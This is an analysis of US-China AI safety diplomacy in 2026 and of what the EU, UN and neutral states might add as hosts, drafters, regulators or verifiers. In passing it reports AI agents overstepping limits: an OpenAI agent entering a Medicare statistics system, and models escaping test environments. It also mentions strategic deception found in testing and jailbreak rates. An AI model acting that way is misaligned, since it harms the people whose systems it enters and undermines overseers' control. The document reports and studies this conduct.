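# The European Union, the United Nations and neutral states in AI safety diplomacy with China

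## What is missing in AI safety diplomacy with China, and what could outsiders add?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. People can misuse a system, for instance to attack a hospital's computers, or its operators can lose control of it. Governments discuss AI safety with each other because a model that runs in one country can do damage in another, and because no government can see everything that foreign laboratories are building.

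The United States and China matter most here because they build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. They are also rivals who share little technical information. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that Chinese developers release almost all of their models openly. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it, and alter it without the developer's knowledge, so the original safeguards are hard to keep in place. If only one of the two countries adopts a safety measure, it will only partly protect everyone else.

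The European Union, the United Nations, neutral states and groups of middle powers have tried, as outsiders, to get a say in AI safety diplomacy with China. A neutral state here means one that both Washington and Beijing accept as a host or go-between, whether or not it is legally neutral, as Switzerland is. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China with real diplomatic or economic weight, though scholars dispute which states qualify.

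Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official talks, or track 1, government representatives act for their states and can commit them. In unofficial talks, or track 2, experts speak only for themselves. In track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity or alongside experts. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), one such US-China dialogue has existed since 2023 and held its third round in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese agencies and think tanks took part, and the American participants included the Asia Society.

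Unofficial talks are not binding, but they have been much steadier than official ones. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for two days to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It was their thirteenth round, while the two governments had by then held one round of official talks.

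### The official channel from 2023 to 2026

The official channel dates from November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the two governments described it differently. The White House described government talks to address the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement listed AI alongside matters such as counter-narcotics.

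The United States and China held their first government-to-government dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks went badly, and MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, and a State Department official, Seth Center, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade. Later that year, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and then formal discussion of AI risk stopped.

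It did not resume until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Five weeks later, Donald Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article written just after the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue the narrow purpose of keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. China's announcement gave no agenda.

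The wait lasted about eighteen weeks. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. Bessent suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China did not respond publicly. Xinhua's *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. But four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

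The restarted dialogue began inside a trade negotiation, with trade negotiators in charge. This helps because the trade talks are frequent and have the leaders' attention. But it also ties AI safety to a relationship that could worsen over tariffs, and the current tariff truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the firmest result so far. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further round in November, and an incident channel through which each can warn the other of serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the White House account on those points but not on the name. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both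 leaders had adopted the term. Chinese statements kept calling it an AI dialogue.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date for a separate round, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the work Bessent had described, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

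Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. At the summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account contains no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Officials may have held a working session that neither side publicized, or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, neither government had announced a threshold, a staffing plan or a joint document from the exchange. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)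 reported that the leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel leaves out

Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipout of the New York talks, although they are the issue Beijing has pressed hardest to reopen. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is right, because safety talks that turned into bargaining over chips would probably stall. But it also means the talks cannot address China's largest grievance.

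The missing definitions are a more immediate problem. Neither government has made public what counts as an incident, who would staff the line, or what the other side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An alert could even increase that risk if the side receiving it has no agreed way to tell a real accident from a cover story.

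Setting a threshold is hard. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado argue that triggers work only if everyone knows what counts as an incident in each area of risk, and who holds which data at each stage of an incident. They also want the criteria to cover patterns of small events, which may matter together even when no single one does. The American formula, "national security event", meets none of these conditions. It leaves the judgment to the government whose model caused the incident, and that government has reasons to keep quiet.

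It is also unclear whether the channel will last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use as their model the two militaries' talks on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They think such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The AI talks are narrow enough, but they have not been regular, with more than two years between the first and second sessions.

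Finally, the announced terms include no duty to inform any other state, and neither government's stated position gives third countries access to the line. The omission may be deliberate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. By contrast, China's foreign ministry spokesperson called the United Nations the "main channel" for AI governance, with the bilateral dialogue running alongside it, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

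### Who would get a warning?

An incident in Australia shows why that matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

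The US-China channel did not exist in June, and it probably would not have been used if it had. OpenAI would first have had to tell the US government about the breach, but nothing either side has published about the channel requires companies to do so. US officials would then have had to decide whether the breach was a national security event. They would probably have decided it was not, because it affected a statistics portal and no patient data leaked.

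If the agent had copied millions of patient files and the US government had judged this serious, it would have warned China under the channel. Australia, whose system the agent had broken into, would have had no claim to a warning. The United States might well have warned Australia anyway because the two are close allies, but a country without such an alliance could not count on being warned.

The answer depends on which country the model comes from. Based on Bessent's description, the table below assumes that each government reports incidents involving its own country's models.

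| Incident | Warning under the channel | Who has no assured warning |
|---|---|---|
| An American model breaks into an Australian government system | Washington tells Beijing, if it judges the incident serious enough | Australia |
| A Chinese model does the same | Beijing tells Washington, on the same condition | Australia, unless Washington passes the news on |
| A model from a third country's laboratory causes damage in the US or China | None, since neither power has a model of its own to report | Both powers, and any other state at risk |
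| A criminal group alters a Chinese open-weight model and attacks several countries | Uncertain, since Beijing may know no more than the victims do | All the victims |

The third row describes an old worry. A 2024 Lawfare article described a scenario in which China learns that a third state's leading laboratory has trained a very advanced system, which has started to amass resources on stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington on a hotline, and the two have perhaps minutes to act. But the people best placed to shut the system down would be in the third state, which the hotline does not include. Other states may therefore be able to help in an emergency, as well as being at risk from one.

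There is still a serious case for keeping the channel small. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends a voluntary, bilateral line that carries only technical information and that the two sides keep in practice through routine exchanges. Adding members would bring more competing agendas and slow coordination. Chinese experts disagree about this. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed club of technological powers and wants the Global South included. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarizes both views.

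The argument for a small channel seems largely right for an emergency between the United States and China. Such a channel does little for Australia, but a seat on the US-China line would not have helped it much either. Australia lacked a rule requiring OpenAI or the US government to promptly tell a state when a model has entered its systems. Such a rule could exist alongside a two-party hotline without slowing it down.

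### What a third party can do

Scholars of mediation have studied for decades what an outsider can add to a dispute between stronger parties. The classic account, *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985), draws on eight case studies, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and Algerian mediation over the American hostages in Iran in 1980–81, and identifies three roles for a mediator. A communicator carries messages between parties who cannot or will not speak directly. A formulator suggests solutions that the parties cannot propose because of their own commitments. A manipulator uses its own power and resources to move the parties towards agreement.

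Each role requires more than the one before. The communicator needs tact and accuracy. The formulator also needs inventiveness and an understanding of what the parties want, as opposed to what they demand. The manipulator needs leverage as well. Zartman and Touval identify three sources of it: the parties' need for a way out, the mediator's ability to shift its weight towards one side or the other, and side payments that the mediator can offer or withhold. The first matters most, and a mediator can strengthen the parties' sense of that need but cannot create it.

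Their most surprising finding is that mediators don't have to be impartial. Washington accepted Algeria as a mediator in the Iran hostage crisis because Algerian diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. Parties care whether a mediator can produce an acceptable outcome, and closeness to one side helps if the mediator can persuade that side to agree. An American ally could therefore play a part in AI diplomacy with China, provided that Beijing believes it can influence Washington.

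The theory only partly applies to AI. Most of the eight cases involved wars, border disputes or hostages, where delay hurt both sides. Washington and Beijing face no comparable stalemate over AI, and they are already talking without help. Much of what outsiders do in this field is also not mediation in the strict sense. Their work can be divided into six roles: host, messenger, drafter, source of shared facts, regulator and verifier.

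A host supplies a venue, security and discretion, and needs little beyond the consent of both sides. Diplomats call this "good offices" rather than mediation because the host proposes no terms. In 2026 the two powers have hardly needed it. Their leaders met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and the New York talks took place in offices lent by the bank JPMorgan. A host becomes more valuable when relations are so poor that neither side wants to travel to the other's capital, or when experts want to meet away from both governments.

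A messenger passes messages between the two governments, a role that Zartman and Touval call the communicator and that also counts as good offices. It needs access to decision-makers in both capitals, and both governments must trust it to report accurately. With three leaders' meetings in seven months, there is little need for a messenger. Another freeze like that of 2024–26 would create one, but access takes years to build, so a state that hopes to be useful then would have to start early.

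Outsiders have more room to act as drafters, the counterpart of the formulator. The incident channel lacks definitions, thresholds and a procedure for what follows an alert, and someone outside both governments could write them. The drafter would need technical knowledge of how AI systems fail and a realistic sense of what each side would sign. Cai says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A text written elsewhere might avoid that objection, but a drafter who presented it as the start of a global regime would lose Washington's support.

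Negotiators also need shared facts. If one side thinks loss of control is a remote and speculative risk and the other thinks it has already seen examples, they will disagree about thresholds however well an agreement is drafted. Scientific panels can supply such facts, as can AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. These bodies need expertise, enough access to models to report something new, and members whom both countries take seriously. There is some sign of demand in Beijing. The think tank essay that reserved leadership for the two powers relied on the International AI Safety Report, a multinational review of the science, for its claim that general-purpose AI is advancing fast.

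A regulator works on companies instead of governments, so it doesn't need the consent of Washington or Beijing. It needs legal authority, staff who can check what companies tell it, and a market that developers do not want to lose. Of the six roles, the regulator's fits the Medicare case best, because a law could require a developer to report a breach directly to the state concerned. It also comes closest to manipulation, because a regulator can use market access as a reward or penalty. Zartman and Touval warn that penalties cause resentment and can make a mediator unwelcome. A government that fines Chinese or American developers may later find it harder to act as a trusted messenger.

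A verifier checks, by technical or other means, that a party keeps a commitment. It needs access to laboratories, data centers or records, and methods that reveal a violation without exposing trade or military secrets. Above all, it needs a commitment it can check. So far the two governments have announced only that they will talk and set up a line for warnings. Until they define an incident, a verifier could not establish that one of them had failed to report one.

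## Why is China hard to engage on AI safety?

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect, which might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") (2026).

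In the same party journal essay, Qing Yuan also accuses unnamed countries of splitting the world's AI industry with export controls, and wants cooperation to begin with climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. The obstacles to engaging China on AI safety come mostly from these positions and from American policy. Some of these obstacles affect almost no one but Washington.

### Safety as part of a package

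China's government seldom treats AI safety as a subject of its own. Its basic statement on AI is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it proposed to other states in October 2023. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) compares the Initiative with Chinese policy papers from 2019, 2022 and 2024 and finds the message remarkably consistent. China wants states to write AI rules mainly at the United Nations, with a larger voice for developing countries, and each country to keep its own values and policies. The Initiative also supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. A commentary on the website China-US Focus says China opposes "technological blockades, bloc confrontation and monopolistic control".

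The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert report with mostly Chinese contributors, presents the Initiative, the plan and China's domestic safety frameworks as one body of policy that balances development with safety. The measures range from technical supervision to promoting industry.

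This makes narrow agreements harder. A negotiator who wants a one-page agreement on testing models for dangerous capabilities may get a counter-offer that adds computing power for poor countries, a larger UN role and a promise not to impose anyone's regulatory model. Some of these demands have a basis. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put the share of a few developed countries at 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in AI. China has less reason to complain about this concentration than most of the countries it speaks for, since Chinese laboratories build some of the world's most capable models.

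China's insistence on the UN as the "main channel" also has a strategic use. Camp and Bachman think China probably wants to stop the United States from having sole control of global safety standards. But China does not make the UN a condition for talking. According to Global Times, its foreign ministry has also called the dialogue with Washington an important pathway.

China's preference for the UN is no obstacle for most other countries, but Europeans run into trouble over regulation. Qing Yuan rejects any single regulatory template and contrasts the West, which starts from individual rights, with developing countries, which give weight to the public interest and the right to develop. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) on *Qiushi*'s website, calls the EU's strict regulation bad for innovation. A European proposal that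 looks like an export of EU law would therefore get a poor initial reception in Beijing. A small state with no regulatory model to promote has an easier time, especially if it can also offer training to poorer countries.

Everyone has trouble deciding which topics to discuss first. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate the value and feasibility of twelve possible topics for US-China talks. The highest combined ratings went to the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. None of Qing Yuan's opening topics is among them. Work on flood warnings might build some trust over several years, but neither side would learn how the other tests a model.

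### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to choose between them each time. Qing Yuan uses it in a single paragraph for both the safety baseline that keeps AI under human control and the national security that other countries supposedly invoke too often.

Translation can change what a government seems to have promised. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is *anquan kekong*, which Kimmel translates as "secure and controllable". An American official might take this to mean that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities and can shut it down. A Chinese official could take it to mean that the country's networks don't depend on foreign technology. Kimmel points out that in cybersecurity the same vocabulary has been used both for protecting users and for protecting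 domestic technology against foreign threats. If both governments signed a statement containing the phrase, each could honor its own interpretation and conclude that the other had broken the agreement.

A third sense of "safety" is "content security", which means stopping AI systems from producing politically sensitive text. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that Beijing has historically put this first. A Chinese model can pass a demanding content-security test and still help someone make a pathogen.

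English terminology is not much more precise at the moment. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, extends the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" to hardware, calling AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". Even the meaning of the *Qiushi* warning depends partly on translation. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

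Ambiguous terminology affects Europeans and neutral states as much as Americans (German *Sicherheit*, like Chinese *anquan*, can mean either safety or security), but it is also the easiest obstacle to reduce. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have been publishing a glossary of AI terms from their unofficial talks in installments. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* quotes an expert who lists terminology among the regular subjects of US-China discussions. Drafters can also replace abstract nouns with descriptions of specific events. "A model has copied itself to a server that its operator does not control" means the same thing in English and Chinese, and an engineer can check whether it happened.

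### Who speaks for China?

A foreign government that wants to discuss frontier models with China can approach several ministries, but none covers the whole subject. The table follows Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which maps both countries' institutions.

| Chinese body | Its powers over AI | Its limits as a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers generative AI services, requires security assessments, regulates algorithms and online content | Has close ties to the party's propaganda system |
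| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Has no overall authority over model risk |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment, data centers | Concentrates on infrastructure and industry, not on model safety |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Network policing, cybercrime, intelligence | Are less visible to foreign negotiators |
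| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks | Lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the others |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade tools | Must give way to higher-ranking bodies on strategic technology |

The armed forces follow frontier AI through a separate chain. The Asia Society calls the result an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who know how to test a model are not the people who can commit the government.

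The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, is a network rather than an agency. Its members include Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Foreigners sometimes take it for a Chinese version of the American or British testing institutes. Several of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't, and it has no authority to negotiate.

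The United States has a similar problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue but has few staff working on it and little experience in AI policy.

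Accounts of the 2024 talks in Geneva differ on how much the choice of delegates mattered. The *Foreign Affairs* article, like MacCarthy and Schonander, blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. The Asia Society says the American side also relied on generalists from the White House and State Department. China did not send only diplomats, since Camp and Bachman list the cyberspace regulator and the ministries of science and of industry in its delegation, as well as the foreign ministry. Including these technical ministries did not guarantee a technical discussion, because they may have sent people who were not technical or who had no instructions to discuss testing.

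European and Swiss officials deal with the same Chinese agencies as American officials, but which agencies matter depends on what they are trying to do. A country hosting talks can work through the Chinese foreign ministry alone. An institute that wants to run joint tests needs a Chinese laboratory and someone in the government who will let it take part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations subject to export restrictions, which is a further difficulty for American officials but less of a problem for a European institute.

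### The chip dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent computing time on such chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The requirement applies worldwide, and also if a data center later changes its customers. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

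China objected within a day of the announcement. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it broke understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry was complaining about AI safety talks, but BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and that the Treasury helped write it. The Treasury, which asks China to share warnings about AI incidents, is therefore also responsible for cutting off Chinese companies' computing power.

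That overlap feeds a suspicion, which Chinese commentators have voiced for some time, that American talk of safety serves a blockade. Kimmel mentions a recent opinion article in Chinese state media which claimed that the United States has conflated the two. An article from Tsinghua CISS argues more subtly that Americans, by stressing "existential risks" from "frontier models", cast Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, which leaves other countries out. The World Internet Conference report says that export controls and a zero-sum mindset leave less room for cooperation on safety.

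The suspicion that AI safety talks are meant to hold China back has some basis, because American policy does aim to hold back Chinese frontier AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the export controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. Any agreement to slow down would also preserve any lead the United States had at the time. But the controls came a year before the first agreement to hold AI talks, and Washington's public proposals, on incident warnings and testing methods, would not require China to give up any computing power. The suspicion is therefore much more reasonable when applied to a pause than to an exchange of test methods.

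Mutual suspicion, for which both sides have grounds, can spoil exchanges on AI safety between China and the United States. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, and the Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read this as a bid for American technology. Beijing, in turn, sees American laboratories as part of the national security state because they work closely with security agencies.

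In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) rejects the idea of letting China trade safety measures for chips. He thinks safety work takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a government would do it badly as a reluctant concession. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would walk away. His objection seems right for safety work that is hard to check, such as how thoroughly a laboratory tests its models.

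Beijing's grievance is mainly with Washington, and to a lesser extent with Europeans, chiefly over Dutch limits on exports of chipmaking machines. Neutral states may be worse placed than they look. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will end up in China. Singapore could therefore share a complaint with Beijing, which might help it as a host, but Washington could also treat it as part of the diversion problem.

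### What Western governments fear

The most serious Western objection to technical talks is that sharing safety knowledge can also reveal how to make models more capable. A team that learns how to test whether a model can design a pathogen also learns something about how to make a model that can. The *Foreign Affairs* article suggests discussing how to run tests without revealing their contents. Experts could compare ways to organize a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without sharing the prompts that work. They could discuss filters outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. For studies in which people do laboratory work with an AI's help, they could compare security rules and harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments.

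Sheehan thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the two effects so neatly in advance. But the safety gains could be large where safeguards are weak. In US government tests using standard methods for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time. Comparable American models did so 8 percent of the time. Since anyone can download such a model, better safeguards on it would benefit Americans too.

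Some also fear that talks give Beijing only prestige. Kimmel, who favors talks, concedes that both governments may want to appear responsible while doing nothing, and that long negotiations suit whoever prefers the status quo. Sheehan argues that dialogue can be useful without trust. American officials can't take a Chinese official's word that China takes a risk "very seriously". But over several meetings they can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards, because a detailed account of a testing program is harder to fake than a pledge.

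People worry more about China's record of keeping promises. The usual example is cyber theft. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage. The agreement did not last, and Kimmel thinks it was unenforceable from the start because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

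The *Foreign Affairs* article gives a more encouraging example. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an outcry at home and abroad, China punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of embryos and set up a national ethics committee. China's rules are now close to Western ones, at least on paper. China had its own reasons to tighten these rules, and it did not have to let foreign inspectors in. It will probably keep a promise about AI more reliably if the promise resembles the gene-editing rules than if it resembles the pledge on cyber theft.

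Finally, Western officials worry about who their Chinese counterparts are. The World Internet Conference report shows why. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the program behind it. It lists European academics as contributors alongside Alibaba, China Mobile, the state broadcaster's internet company and the *People's Daily* website. European names are therefore attached to a report that attacks export controls, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every line.

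Yet distance from the state would make these experts less useful. The *Foreign Affairs* article recommends people from CnAISDA's member institutions because they have both technical knowledge and access to officials. Zartman and Touval likewise found that closeness to one party can make a go-between more effective. The sensible precaution is to assume that whatever participants hear may reach the Chinese government, and to choose what to share with that in mind.

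Leakage is mainly an American concern, because American companies hold most of the secrets. A European or Swiss institute without a frontier model has less to lose from leaks. But it has just as much reason to worry about lending its reputation to a Chinese campaign, and perhaps more, because its independence is a large part of what it offers.

### When other disputes interrupt the talks

China has repeatedly broken off useful talks to protest about something else. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change. Kimmel traces the pattern to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet in 2001. China sees talks partly as a favor that it can withdraw without losing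 much.

China can leave even an emergency line unanswered. After a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link that the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The same could happen during an AI incident that embarrassed Beijing.

Kimmel polled 13 experts on the chances of progress with China on twelve topics. The seven former American officials, who had negotiated with China, gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six experts, who take part in unofficial AI talks, were more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample is tiny and Kimmel found most participants through personal contacts, so the exact ratings mean little. The difference between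 the two groups is easier to believe, because the former officials have seen many more talks collapse.

In November 2026, a serious dispute over AI did not stop Trump and Xi from discussing it. Washington announced its chip rule on the 16th, Beijing threatened countermeasures on the 17th, and the two leaders met on the 19th, the day the rule took effect. On the 20th, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. But Xi was hosting the APEC summit and had strong reasons not to spoil it, so a dispute over Taiwan in an ordinary month would be a harder test of whether AI talks can continue.

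Other countries can lose access to Beijing too. The EU has disputes with China over trade and Ukraine. China froze political ties with Norway, an experienced mediator, for six years after the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident. But China rarely quarrels with every country at once, so a state that has no dispute with it may still be able to talk to Beijing when Washington cannot.

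### How worried is Beijing?

Most of these obstacles would matter less if Chinese leaders were worried enough about AI to work around them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework drawn up under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said future AI might acquire resources and copy itself autonomously, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

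Practical work has followed more slowly. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 large language models in seven areas of frontier risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers must get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed independent monitors inside its companies.

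Beijing has reason to worry about Chinese models too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

On a charitable reading, China's stated concern about AI safety is sincere. A ruling party that cares so much about control has good reason to fear a technology that might escape its control. The frameworks are two years old and address Chinese developers, so they are hard to explain as a show for foreigners. The *Qiushi* essay appeared in Chinese, in a journal that party officials read. Chinese specialists, including the expert in the CISS report, also tell their American counterparts that some risks are too large for one country to handle.

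A more skeptical reading is that China uses talk of safety to gain standing and market share. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, urges the state to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Zhong Yan accepts that AI could get out of control, but cites an American accident and blames the American preference for markets over safety. In that accident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for stronger AI security because American models such as Mythos could threaten Chinese infrastructure. The *Qiushi* essay contains no call to slow down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, according to jacquesthibs.

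These readings are compatible. Di is an academic and does not set policy, and a government can fear loss of control and still use that fear against a rival, as American officials do when they cite the dangers of Chinese models. The evidence that China's concern is real is fairly strong, because it has spent money and written rules at home without getting anything from abroad in return. There is much less evidence that it would accept limits agreed with foreigners or let them verify its compliance. Its concern is probably enough for exchanges that help it make its own models safer. The best evidence that it would go further would be a decision that harms a Chinese company's business, such as holding back an open-weight model because it failed a biosecurity test.

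## What can the European Union do?

The European Union can act against a dangerous Chinese AI model without waiting for China to do so. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order developers, including Chinese ones, to restrict a model in Europe or withdraw it. The EU also has an embassy in Beijing, summits and regular meetings with Chinese officials, but its diplomacy has achieved almost nothing on AI safety. Regulation looks more promising, though the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and the investigations it has discussed in public concern American companies.

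### The digital dialogues of 2020 and 2023

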